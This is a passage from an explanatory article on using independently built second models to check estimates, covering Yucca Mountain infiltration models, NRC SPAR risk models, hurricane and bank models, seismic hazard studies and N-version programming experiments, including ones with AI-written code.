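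The Idaho team concluded that the old estimates had a sound technical basis and that the deficiencies were mainly failures to follow the quality rules. Reviewers found one coding error that changed the results by about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre a year, and a misprint in a source text had a similar effect. But Sandia's staff could not reproduce all of the soil properties from the surviving records, and could not find approved sources for the figures on how easily water passed through the bedrock. Sandia recommended that DOE leave much of the USGS work out of its licence application.

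### Four times as much water

Sandia called its model MASSIF. Hadgu, Price and colleagues (2011), in *Simulation of Infiltration at Yucca Mountain*, describe it as a water budget. Leaving aside some details of snow, the calculation is:

net infiltration = rain and snowmelt + water flowing in from uphill − water running off − increase in soil moisture − evaporation and plant uptake

The program does this calculation every day for each 30-metre square of ground. Sorooshian and colleagues explain that the answer is so uncertain in a desert because it is a small difference between two large numbers. For the present climate, Sandia estimated that 173.6 millimetres of rain and snow fell in an average year and that evaporation and plants removed 151.6. A 5 percent error in the second figure is 7.6 millimetres, more than half of Sandia's estimate of net infiltration and twice the USGS estimate.

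The board compared the two models' results for the present climate and for the two climates that DOE expected to follow. All amounts are averages in millimetres a year.

| Climate | Years from now | Sandia: rain and snow | Sandia: infiltration | USGS: rain and snow | USGS: infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present day | 0–600 | 174 | 14.3 | 189 | 3.6 |
| Monsoon | 601–2,000 | 275 | 25.5 | 301 | 8.6 |
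| Glacial transition | 2,001–10,000 | 283 | 30.0 | 316 | 13.4 |

Sandia assumed less rainfall in every climate, so rainfall can't explain why its estimate is higher. The estimate is about four times the older one for today's climate, but just over twice as high for the later glacial climate, which covers most of the 10,000 years.

Measurements from inside the mountain agreed better with the lower figure. Rock gets warmer with depth, and water seeping down from the surface is cooler, so heavy infiltration should lower the temperature underground. It should also dilute the chloride in the water, because chloride becomes concentrated when most of the rain evaporates. Jim Houseworth, a hydrologist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used a model of water flow through the rock to predict both effects for four values from Sandia's range for the present climate (4.0, 10.1, 14.5 and 33.8 millimetres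 a year). Measurements from boreholes and tunnels agreed best with the low end of the range. The higher values gave chloride concentrations about a tenth of those measured.

This test also depends on a model, and scientists do not fully understand how salts move through desert soil. In the U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's *Panel on Postclosure Performance* (2007), the hydrologist Scott Tyler showed nitrogen measurements from a borehole at nearby Yucca Flat, where chloride followed much the same pattern. He could reproduce the nitrogen measurements only by making unrealistic assumptions about plant roots. But the temperature evidence does not depend on salt, and it also pointed to the low end.

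### What the new team could not use

Sandia's estimate was high largely because of its inputs. The work plan ruled out new data collection, although the team did make some field measurements of soil depth. DOE's quality reviewers had disallowed some older measurements. USGS scientists had measured some soil depths before the project's quality rules existed, and those measurements never entered the current database. Soil depth matters because thin soil can hold little water before the water drains into the rock. In Sandia's calculations, up to 97 percent of the infiltration occurred where the soil was half a metre deep or less.

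One of the disallowed data sets, which the board called rare and valuable, recorded changes in moisture as water from a natural event soaked into the mountain. It was rejected partly because it was poorly documented and partly because DOE had not let its reviewers talk to the scientists responsible. That rule kept the review independent, but those scientists could have supplied the missing details.

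To replace the missing soil properties, Sandia matched Yucca Mountain's soils by texture to soils at Hanford, Washington, whose properties other researchers had measured. For the most widespread type of soil, this gave a rate of water flow about a tenth of the USGS value. Sandia's values for the bedrock, however, were higher than the USGS's. The USGS had assumed, partly from field observations, that minerals filled the cracks in the rock. Sandia's scientists saw in the field that some cracks were partly open, and included open cracks in their upper estimate. In one rock layer, this raised the average ease of flow about a thousandfold.

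The USGS had also calibrated its rock properties, adjusting them until a simulation reproduced measured changes in moisture. Sandia did not calibrate its model to the site. Calibration might have shown early on that so much open rock let in too much water, though it would not have guaranteed correct predictions for a wetter future. Finally, Sandia left out evaporation and plant uptake from the top layer of bedrock under the soil. Field studies at Yucca Mountain had found plants rooting in soil-filled cracks in this layer and drawing water from them.

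### Splitting the difference

With so many changes at once, the totals alone can't show which ones mattered. To find out, Sandia's scientists swapped parts between the models, as Axtell and colleagues had done on a small scale with Sugarscape. They ran both programs on one watershed, Drill Hole Wash, for a single test year, with almost the same rainfall each time. They used each laboratory's soil and rock values in turn, and ran the USGS program with and without water loss from bedrock. The results are in millimetres a year.

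| Soil and rock values | Sandia program | USGS program without bedrock loss | USGS program with bedrock loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia's | 37 | 42 | 23 |
| USGS's | 14 | 12 | 8 |

Sandia's complete model gives 37 millimetres and the complete USGS model gives 8, a difference of 29. One way to divide that difference is to start with Sandia's model and change one thing at a time. Putting the USGS soil and rock values into Sandia's program lowers the result to 14, changing to the USGS program lowers it to 12, and switching on bedrock loss lowers it to 8. Divided this way, the inputs account for 23 of the 29 millimetres, the code for 2 and bedrock loss for 4. Someone reading only these figures would conclude that bedrock loss matters little.

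If the program is changed first, with Sandia's values still in place, the USGS program gives 42 millimetres, which widens the gap. Switching on bedrock loss then cuts the result to 23, and changing the soil and rock values cuts it to 8. In this order, bedrock loss accounts for 19 millimetres and the soil and rock values for 15. Only one other order is possible, because only the USGS program can simulate bedrock loss.

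| Order of changes | Effect of inputs | Effect of code | Effect of bedrock loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, code, bedrock loss (37, 14, 12, 8) | −23 | −2 | −4 |
| Code, bedrock loss, inputs (37, 42, 23, 8) | −15 | +5 | −19 |
| Code, inputs, bedrock loss (37, 42, 12, 8) | −30 | +5 | −4 |

Every row adds up to −29 millimetres, and no row is more correct than the others. The shares vary because the changes affect one another. With Sandia's values, a lot of water reaches the bedrock, so evaporation and roots can remove a lot of it. With the USGS values, there is less water to begin with, so they remove less. An analyst could average the three rows, which would attribute about 23 millimetres to the inputs and 9 to bedrock loss, with the code offsetting about 3. But averaging would obscure how much more bedrock loss matters with Sandia's inputs than with the USGS inputs.

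The effects are more consistent when expressed as ratios. Using Sandia's soil and rock values multiplies the result by 2.6 to 3.5, depending on the program. Leaving out bedrock loss multiplies it by 1.5 with the USGS values and 1.8 with Sandia's. Changing the program raises the result in one case and lowers it in the other, by less than a fifth each time. Whatever the order of the changes, the inputs had the largest effect, bedrock loss had the second largest, and the two programs gave similar results when they performed the same calculation. The U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board found no significant errors in either model's computational approach, and judged that the models should lead to essentially the same estimates of repository performance if both used all the relevant site data.

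The swaps also exposed a quirk in the old program. With Sandia's values, infiltration stopped abruptly in every square where it would have fallen below a certain amount. This didn't happen with the USGS values, so a reviewer who ran the old program only on its own inputs would have missed it.

### Better records and worse data

MASSIF's one clear advantage was its treatment of uncertainty, which the board considered more complete than the older model's. The USGS had produced low, middle and high infiltration maps for each climate. Sandia's team ran its model 40 times for each climate, with a new combination of uncertain values each time, which gave a spread of results as well as an average. For the present climate, the mean was 14.3 millimetres and the standard deviation was 8.7. The results extended down to values close to the USGS estimate, with a tenth at 4.0 millimetres or below.

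DOE then used that low end. Before passing Sandia's results to its model of the whole repository, it gave more weight to those that agreed with the temperature and chloride measurements. The board refused to endorse this for two reasons. DOE had treated the formula for scoring agreement as an arbitrary choice, while newer research indicated that a valid formula had to describe the actual errors in the model and the data. DOE also applied the same weights to future climates, although the measurements reflected only the modern one. The second objection seems more serious, since most of the assessment concerned a much wetter period.

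The board wanted DOE to use the site data from the start to calibrate the model. It recommended requalifying the old measurements, which means checking them by other methods until they met the quality rules. For instance, scientists could recalibrate the moisture readings by testing rock cores that DOE still had in storage.

Sorooshian and colleagues praised MASSIF's documentation and found that an outside expert could follow the work and reproduce the results. But they concluded that the model did not give a credible picture of where water enters the mountain, which was its stated purpose, mainly because there were too few measurements from the site. They also criticised the model for ignoring sideways flow underground and for resetting the soil to dry conditions every year, so that moisture could not build up over a run of wet years. The model predicted little infiltration beneath the washes,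 the usually dry stream beds where hydrologists expect water to collect and sink.

They were concerned that the infiltration estimates might be too low in particular places, whereas the board thought the overall average was too high. Both could be true. Overestimating the average makes a safety assessment more cautious, but missing a wet patch above the waste could make it understate the risk, and the panel thought finding such places might matter more than the average.

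Hadgu and colleagues report that DOE nevertheless used MASSIF to support its licence application. DOE had asked for a model with traceable records, and Sandia delivered one. The older model had poorer records, but it was based on years of measurements at the site and fitted the evidence from underground better. Sorooshian's panel suggested that DOE could compare those measurements with the new model's predictions, even if the quality rules kept them out of the model itself.

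## What does comparison with an unrelated model show?

The Department of Energy acquired a second infiltration model for Yucca Mountain because people distrusted the first. Some regulators permanently keep a second model to check the estimates companies send them. A regulator may not be allowed to see a company's code, or may lack the staff to study it, but it can run its own model on the same problem and compare the answers.

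### Setting up a comparison

Reviewers first choose a case that both models can run, such as the same reactor with the same pump out of service for the same three months. They then decide how large a difference they will accept, ideally before they see the results, because a gap is easy to excuse afterwards. Both teams run the case. If the results differ by more than the accepted amount, the reviewers look for the cause by comparing intermediate figures, or by swapping inputs between the programs as Sandia did. Finally, they decide which model has to change. Sometimes neither does, because the two teams made different but defensible judgements.

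If two models' estimates of the same quantity differ by a factor of r, at least one is wrong by a factor of √r or more, though the comparison does not show which. For example, suppose one estimate is 100 times the other. If the true value is ten times the lower estimate, both are wrong by a factor of 10. If it is anywhere else, one of them is wrong by more.

Agreement between the two models makes it less likely that the result comes from one team's programming slip or from an assumption that only one team made. It does not limit how large the error could be. Two identical estimates could both be wrong by a factor of 1,000 if the teams shared a bad data set or made the same mistake, which is called correlated error. Agreement is stronger evidence when the teams had less in common, and it covers only the cases they compared.

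### How a fault tree produces a risk estimate

The owner of each American nuclear plant has a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how likely various accidents are. The NRC has its own set, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, which Idaho National Laboratory maintains. Coyne (2024), in *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*, counts 67 of them, covering every operating plant.

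The model's main output is the core damage frequency, the predicted number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's core. To calculate it, analysts start with an initiating event, such as the loss of the plant's outside power supply. They draw an event tree, whose branches show which safety systems then work and which fail. For each system, they draw a fault tree, which traces its failure back to the component failures that could cause it.

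If any one of several failures would be enough to cause the event, the analysts join them with an OR gate and, when the probabilities are small, add them as an approximation. If all the failures must happen together, they use an AND gate and, when the failures are independent, multiply the probabilities.

Take a hypothetical plant that loses outside power 0.03 times a year and has two backup diesel generators. Each generator can fail to start (probability 0.01), stop running (0.03) or lose its cooling (0.01), which adds up to 0.05. The chance that both fail separately is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. A common cause, such as contaminated fuel, could also disable both at once, and the analysts put that at 0.001, for a total of 0.0035. Finally, they assume a 1 in 10 chance that nobody restores power before the batteries run out and the core overheats:

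0.03 × 0.0035 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00001 a year, or about once in 100,000 years

A cut set is a minimal combination of failures that leads to core damage. In one cut set here, outside power is lost, the first generator fails to start, the second stops, and nobody restores power in time. The NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013) explains that the plant's total core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the accident sequences in the model.

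Two competent analysts can easily get different totals from the same tree. If one put the common-cause probability at 0.005 instead of 0.001, the total would more than double. Common-cause failures are rare, so there is little data to show which estimate is right.

### Baselines and violations

The NRC's own comparisons look reassuring. According to its quality plan, about 80 percent of the core damage frequencies from SPAR models were within a factor of 2 of the owners' figures. The comparisons cover accidents that begin with internal events, such as equipment failures, but not earthquakes or other outside hazards. Most of the differences arose because owners used their own plant's equipment records while the NRC used industry averages. In some cases, a few modelling assumptions accounted for a large gap.

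David Lochbaum, of the campaign group the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the two sets of models in another way and got a very different picture. When inspectors find a safety violation, the NRC rates it green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing risk. Lochbaum (2015), in *Atomic Speedometers*, collected the yellow and red findings since 2000 and compared the NRC's estimate of the risk with the owner's. He expressed the results as car speeds, with every owner's estimate set at 55 miles per hour. Dividing the NRC's speeds by 55 gives these ratios:

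| Violation | NRC's estimate ÷ owner's estimate |
|---|---|
| Oconee, standby shutdown facility | 2 |
| Indian Point 2, steam generator tube leak | 4.3 |
| Browns Ferry, cooling-system valve ("high" entry) | 4.4 |
| Palo Verde, voids in emergency cooling pipes | 6.6 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, flooding | 6.9 |
| Fort Calhoun, trip contactor | 7.1 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped stator, effect on Unit 1 | 12.5 |
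| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped stator, effect on Unit 2 | 15.6 |
| Fort Calhoun, flooding | 38 |
| Monticello, flooding | 40 |
| Browns Ferry, cooling-system valve ("low" entry) | 100 |
| Watts Bar, flooding | 779 |

If both sides were estimating the same thing, the square-root rule implies that at least one of the Watts Bar estimates was wrong by a factor of 28 or more. Lochbaum argued that the models could not support decisions until their results were much closer to each other. The NRC's safety goal is a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 a year. He pointed out that nobody can measure a reactor's accident risk directly, the way police measure a car's speed.

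The NRC compared baselines, which describe a plant in its normal state, while Lochbaum compared the increase in core damage frequency that each violation caused. Two models can agree closely on the baseline and still disagree badly on the increase.

For example, suppose both models give a hypothetical plant a baseline of 2 in 100,000 a year, with a flood barrier keeping the risk from flooding close to zero. An inspector then finds a hole in the barrier. The NRC's analysts assume that a high enough flood comes once in 1,000 years and would damage the core half the time, which adds 50 in 100,000 a year. The owner's analysts assume that such a flood comes once in 10,000 years and that emergency pumps would save the core nine times out of ten, which adds 1 in 100,000 a year. The baselines are identical, but the estimates for the violation differ by a factor of 50. The models already differed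 in their assumptions about flooding, but this didn't affect the results until the barrier failed.

Lochbaum's selection also exaggerates the gap. The NRC uses SPAR models to rate violations, so the yellow and red findings are those where its own risk estimate was high. If a SPAR model understated a risk, the NRC might have rated the violation green or white, and it would not be on the list. The list therefore cannot show how often the owner's estimate is higher than the NRC's.

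In 2004, analysts tested a method for adding floods, fires and earthquakes to the SPAR model of the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. O'Reilly (2005) reports in *Summary of December 16, 2004, Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Users Group Meeting* that the method's estimate for flooding inside the plant was about a quarter of the owner's, and its estimate for fires was about double.

The two sides in Lochbaum's comparison also may not have run the same case. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) says differences between the NRC's assessments and the owners' come largely from the starting conditions and inputs each side assumes, rather than from the models. Some people in the industry think SPAR models are too pessimistic. NRC staff replied that a model with less detail is not necessarily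 more pessimistic.

The large factors are still a concern. Regulators most need a second opinion when a serious violation comes to light, and the finding that 80 percent of the baselines were close is weak evidence of how well the models agree in those cases. Three of the four largest ratios in the table involve flooding, which the 80 percent figure did not cover.

### Correcting the comparison model

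The NRC has worked for years to narrow the differences. O'Reilly lists 20 to 30 modelling issues that caused SPAR results to differ from the owners', about ten of them important. They included how to model the loss of outside power and how likely the seals on the reactor's main pumps were to fail. The NRC's contractors then began comparing the models for 61 plants, cut set by cut set. When they found a difference, they discussed it with the owner's risk analysts and changed the SPAR model where they thought it necessary. Staff had reviewed 52 models this way by 2007, according to the NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*.

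The NRC has a good reason to do this, because a SPAR model should describe the plant as it exists, and the owner knows the plant best. If the owner has installed another generator and the NRC's model leaves it out, the resulting difference has nothing to do with risk. The models also go out of date. The NRC aimed to make major updates to 10 to 12 of its 75 models a year, but completed only six in the 2015 financial year, according to its *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*. At that rate, updating them all would take more than 12 years. The NRC also relies on owners to volunteer their results, and was still asking them to do so in 2021 (Zoulis, *PRA Counterpart Meeting*).

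Adding the missing generator corrects a factual error in the NRC's model and leaves its other assumptions independent. But if the NRC also adopts the owner's estimate of how reliably operators would start that generator, the two results will move closer together even if the estimate is wrong. A later comparison could not detect the error, because both models would contain it.

Some SPAR models contain large pieces of the plant owners' work. The NRC's 2015 status report says that staff extracted the fire model for the Vogtle plant in Georgia from a detailed model that met the national fire-protection standard, and it describes such detailed models as developed by the owners. These contain thousands of fire sequences, and the NRC's main task was to combine similar ones. If the owner had missed a way for fire to spread between two rooms, the NRC's version would probably have left it out too.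 The NRC also worked with the utilities' research organisation, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), on a method for modelling failures in support systems such as cooling water, and then added that method to every SPAR model.

This makes the 80 percent figure harder to interpret. By the time the NRC included it in the 2013 plan, its contractors had spent years changing SPAR models after comparing them with the owners' models. Some of the agreement must come from those changes. A record of how much each pair of models differed before any correction, with the reason for each change, would be better evidence.

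The NRC keeps part of such a record. Its *Risk Assessment of Operational Events Handbook* (2010) says that the manual for each SPAR model has an appendix summarising the comparison results and the differences from the owner's model. Analysts also see a summary of the main differences when they open the model. Someone assessing a violation can therefore check whether it involves a known difference between the two models.

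In 2009, peer-review teams that included industry experts examined two SPAR models, one for each main type of American reactor. They concluded that the models were suitable for checking an owner's assessment and prompting questions about it. This role is more modest than deciding which number is right, and it suits the SPAR models because they are simpler than the models they check.

### The proposal to use the owners' models

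From January to July 2016, the NRC considered giving up its own models because of what they cost to maintain, according to the Inspector General's report. It considered either running the owners' models itself or accepting the owners' results.

The first option would have let the NRC re-run the owner's calculation with different inputs, but any accident sequence missing from the owner's model would also have been missing from the NRC's check. Staff said the industry preferred the second option, but the NRC's steering committee stopped work on it because relying on the owners' results would have compromised the agency's independence.

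Using the owners' models would not have saved money either. Staff estimated that it would cost between $6.5 million and $16.9 million in 2019, compared with $5.4 million for keeping SPAR. By 2025 the cost would fall to between $4.9 million and $6.6 million, but SPAR would still be cheaper at $4.5 million. Owners used at least four different software packages, so NRC analysts would have had to learn them all and could no longer have studied a problem across many plants quickly. The committee ended the work, citing the preliminary costs and a lack of interest from the industry.

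These cost figures are rough. Owners were reluctant to share their costs, so staff estimated labour costs from public Department of Labor data. The NRC's research office had made a separate estimate, but some of the people doing the new one did not know about it. The NRC never finished the new analysis, and by September 2017 it had not formally documented how it did the review or why it rejected the owners' models. The Inspector General recommended documenting both, partly to avoid repeating the work.

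In 2007, the NRC decided against using the owners' models because they were too varied and would not support independent oversight. The question came up again in January 2017, when one utility asked the NRC to use the owner's model whenever it and the NRC's own model differed significantly and the owner's was more detailed and had passed peer review. Under that rule, the NRC would have set its own model aside in just those cases where the comparison had found a problem, although the extra detail might well make the owner's model better.

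### A public hurricane model

Florida built its comparison model because the state could not openly examine the models insurers were using. Hurricane Andrew caused far larger losses in 1992 than insurers had expected from their past claims, and several failed. Insurers then turned to computer models from specialist firms, which treat their code as a trade secret. In 1995 the state created a commission of experts to review these models. The state later paid a group led by Florida International University to build a public model, which came into use in 2006.

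A hurricane loss model simulates thousands of years of storms. For each storm, it estimates the wind speed at every insured building, the damage that wind would do to that type of building, and the share of the repair bill the insurer would pay. Dividing the insurer's total payments by the number of simulated years gives the average annual loss, which insurers use to help justify their premiums.

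The commission requires every modeller to report expected losses for the same standard types of house in each postcode. This makes comparison easier by providing a common case, which Lochbaum's comparison lacked. Models that have passed the commission's review still give different losses for the same houses. Statewide totals can hide some of these differences, because one model may give higher losses than another on the Atlantic coast and lower losses on the Gulf coast. The local differences matter to an insurer with most of its customers in one city.

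When a private model and the public one disagree, regulators can ask the insurer to explain the difference, and they can fully trace how the public model reached its result. They cannot assume that the public model is right. Agreement about the rarest losses is weaker evidence than agreement about ordinary ones, because all the modellers depend on the same historical record of hurricanes, which contains few very strong storms.

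### Banks with the same portfolio

With permission, large banks in the European Union can use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against losses. The models assign each loan a risk weight, and the basic requirement is 8 percent of the weighted amount. If one bank gives a €1 billion loan a risk weight of 20 percent and another gives the same loan 40 percent, the first needs €16 million of capital and the second needs €32 million. Banks therefore have a financial reason to prefer models that produce low risk weights.

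Each year, the European Banking Authority checks whether banks' risk estimates differ for good reasons. For trading risks, it gives every bank the same hypothetical portfolios, and each bank calculates the risk with its own model. Since the portfolios are the same, any difference in the results must come from the banks' models, data or interpretation of the instructions. Loans are harder to compare because banks lend to different borrowers. The authority can compare banks' estimates for large companies that borrow from several of them, and it can check estimates for mortgages and small loans against the defaults that later occurred.

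This exercise has no official model, so supervisors compare each bank's results with those of the other banks. They can see when one bank's estimate is unusually low, but if most banks underestimate a risk, the bank that estimates it correctly will be the outlier.

The EU directive behind the exercise deals with this more explicitly than the NRC's procedures do. Supervisors must investigate unusually low diversity among banks' models as well as unusually high diversity. If a bank's model underestimates risk for reasons that differences in its loans cannot explain, supervisors must take corrective action, but without pushing banks towards a standard or preferred method or encouraging herd behaviour. This is difficult in practice because the easiest way for a bank to avoid another warning is to move closer to the average.

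American regulators also accept comparison as a way to check a bank's model. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued new guidance, SR 26-2, replacing SR 11-7 from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that examining a model's theory may be important in some cases, but comparing it with other models may be more practical in others. The agencies do not say how close the results should be, and they expect the amount of checking to depend on how much the bank relies on the model.

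The agencies also acknowledge that a vendor may not give the bank a model's code, data or method. They still expect the bank to understand how the model works and how well it performs, and to keep comparing its output with real outcomes. The bank can make that comparison without the code, but it would have much more trouble finding out what data the vendor used or why the model gave a particular answer unless the vendor cooperated.

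The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, but covers other kinds of AI model. The agencies call generative and agentic AI novel and rapidly evolving, and leave banks to decide on suitable controls through their ordinary risk management.

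### Two estimates of earthquake risk

Banks can eventually compare their predictions with defaults, but earthquake specialists have much less data for checking theirs in the eastern United States, because large earthquakes there are so rare. To assess a nuclear plant, they need a hazard curve, which shows how often per year the ground at the site is likely to shake harder than any given amount. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and EPRI, working for the utilities, both produced such curves for nuclear sites in the region.

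Livermore and EPRI used the same general method: they asked experts where earthquakes could occur, how often, and how strongly the ground would shake at a given distance, and then combined the answers. Yet at many sites Livermore's average hazard estimate was several times EPRI's. The medians were closer.

Averages can differ so much because one extreme answer has a large effect on them. Suppose five experts estimate how often strong shaking will occur at a site, and give 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 times in 100,000 years. The median is 3 but the average is 20, and almost all of that comes from the fifth expert. Similarly, at Livermore, one of five experts on ground motion favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the other experts' models did. EPRI had organised its experts on earthquake sources into teams that worked from a shared database, while Livermore had questioned its experts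 individually. Livermore went back to its experts with better questions, and its revised estimates in the early 1990s were lower and closer to EPRI's.

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how to avoid a repeat. In its 1997 report, NUREG/CR-6372, the committee concluded that the main difficulties came more from how such studies were organised than from the earth science. It proposed that each expert, besides advocating their own theories, should evaluate the alternatives using the same data as everyone else and defend that evaluation in front of the group.

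Under the SSHAC procedure, a person or small team called the integrator is responsible for the final result. The integrator has to represent the full range of views that well-informed specialists would hold, without simply giving every expert's answer equal weight. Reviewers follow the work from the start so they can object before the study is finished. The committee defined four levels of effort, from a small team reviewing the literature to a panel of experts meeting in a series of workshops.

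The procedure removes disagreements that arise because experts understood a question differently or had not seen the same data. It should preserve real scientific disagreement, which appears as a wider spread in the final estimate. However, it also makes the experts' judgments less independent. Experts who have shared data and argued for months may influence one another, and a persuasive speaker with a wrong theory could shift the whole group.

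In 2012 the same three sponsors published a single model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States, produced with the SSHAC procedure, to replace the Livermore and EPRI versions. Plant owners and the NRC could now start from the same description of where and how often earthquakes occur. They no longer had to reconcile two sets of results, but they also had no second current model for comparison.

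## How independent are independently built models?

The case for a second model assumes that two teams who share nothing will not make the same mistake. If two programs each give a wrong answer on one input in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only one input in a million. Engineers took this reasoning from hardware, where it works well because parts wear out separately. Eckhardt and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, point out that the reasoning does not automatically apply to software, which fails because of design mistakes.

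In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used a pair of programs around Gothenburg, and signals turned red if the two disagreed. Some advocates thought each version would need less testing, and one suggested buying software by mail order from hobbyists.

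### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in an experiment, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In it, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which they had checked extensively.

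Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight failed at once. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 127 inputs on which at least two programs failed, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software research blog Shape of Code.

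About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The students came from two universities, and in the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both.

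### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They said it measured casual classroom programming, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also thought the problem was too small, with a specification of six pages compared with 64 in UCLA's latest study. In that study, six teams had written flight-control software in six languages, and of the 82 faults found before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

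Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted matching faults instead of simultaneous failures and had never tested for independence. Faults that look unrelated can still make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson added that UCLA's specification was long because it prescribed the algorithms. The UCLA programs also had to compare intermediate results at fixed points, which forced them to work in much the same way. Knight and Leveson's programs had failed less often than any UCLA program with a published failure rate.

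The critics were right that a student exercise is not flight software, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the problem they studied. But nobody had shown that a stricter process makes failures independent, and the best evidence was against it. In a NASA-led study, four universities produced 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's, and those programs did not fail independently either. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the study team.

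### Why isolated teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how teams with no contact could fail together. Their key idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* puts it, was that some inputs are more difficult than others. Let *d* be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two teams working separately will both fail on that input with probability *d* × *d*. Averaging over all inputs gives:

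chance that both fail = mean of *d*² = (mean of *d*)² + variance of *d*

Someone who assumes independence calculates only the squared mean and leaves out the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Unless every input is equally hard, the two programs fail together more often than they would if they failed independently.

For example, suppose that *d* is 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and zero on the rest. A single program fails on 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, of inputs. But all the failures fall within the hard tenth, so the true figure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, which is ten times as high. The difference, 0.0009, is the variance of *d*. Keeping the teams further apart would make no difference, because this calculation already assumes that they have no contact.

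Using different methods might help, because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative. If one method has trouble only with one tenth of inputs and the other only with a separate tenth, the two programs never fail on the same input.

The software researchers Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller argued for deliberate variety of this kind. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) looked for it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems instead of students. Using 23 AI models, five kinds of coding software and three programming languages, they produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with a predicted 115. The most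 common mistake was again geometrical. Programs that needed the smallest circle containing three points instead calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

Changing the programming language did little to prevent shared failures. When two programs in different languages both failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in more than half of cases. The proportion was about the same for pairs written with different coding software. So a change of language or supplier is poor evidence that the method is different.

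### What a vote still gains

Defenders of N-version programming can reply that versions need not be fully independent to be useful. Three experiments that rejected independence also measured what happened when three programs voted:

| Experiment | Average failure rate, one program | Average failure rate, three programs voting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 programs | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | about 18 times |
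| NASA, 20 programs | 0.006 | 0.0002 | about 30 times |
| Ron and colleagues, 48 programs | 0.00039 | 0.00013 | about 3 times |

These gains are real but much smaller than independence would produce. Voting would have cut failures to about one in a million, instead of 40 in a million, if Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently at their individual rates.

Majority voting among three programs corrects a mistake that only one of them makes. If two share a mistake, they outvote the correct program. In the study by Ron and colleagues, the worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. On the hardest inputs, voting can make a wrong answer more likely. If the probability *d* that a program fails on an input is 0.6, a majority of three separately written programs will be wrong with probability 0.648.

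Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much voting among programs improves reliability. They had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems, and counted a program as reliable if it passed every test for its problem. The average reliability was 0.88 for single programs and 0.91 for groups of five that voted. This gain was 44 percent of what would be expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same AI model, the figure was below 30 percent. The choice of AI models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

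A partial gain may be enough for ordinary software, but not for the extreme reliability claims that some safety cases need. American regulators look for no more than one failure in a billion hours for critical aircraft systems, and a single test computer would take more than 100,000 years to run that long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. An engineer who multiplies two small failure rates to reach one in a billion is assuming independence without being able to test it.

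### Nine packages and one survey

Disagreements between versions can also help reviewers find faults, even without a vote. Between 1990 and 1994, Les Hatton and Andy Roberts compared commercial programs for processing seismic data, which oil companies use to picture the rock underground. The companies had developed these programs in secret from each other but based large parts of them on the same published mathematics.

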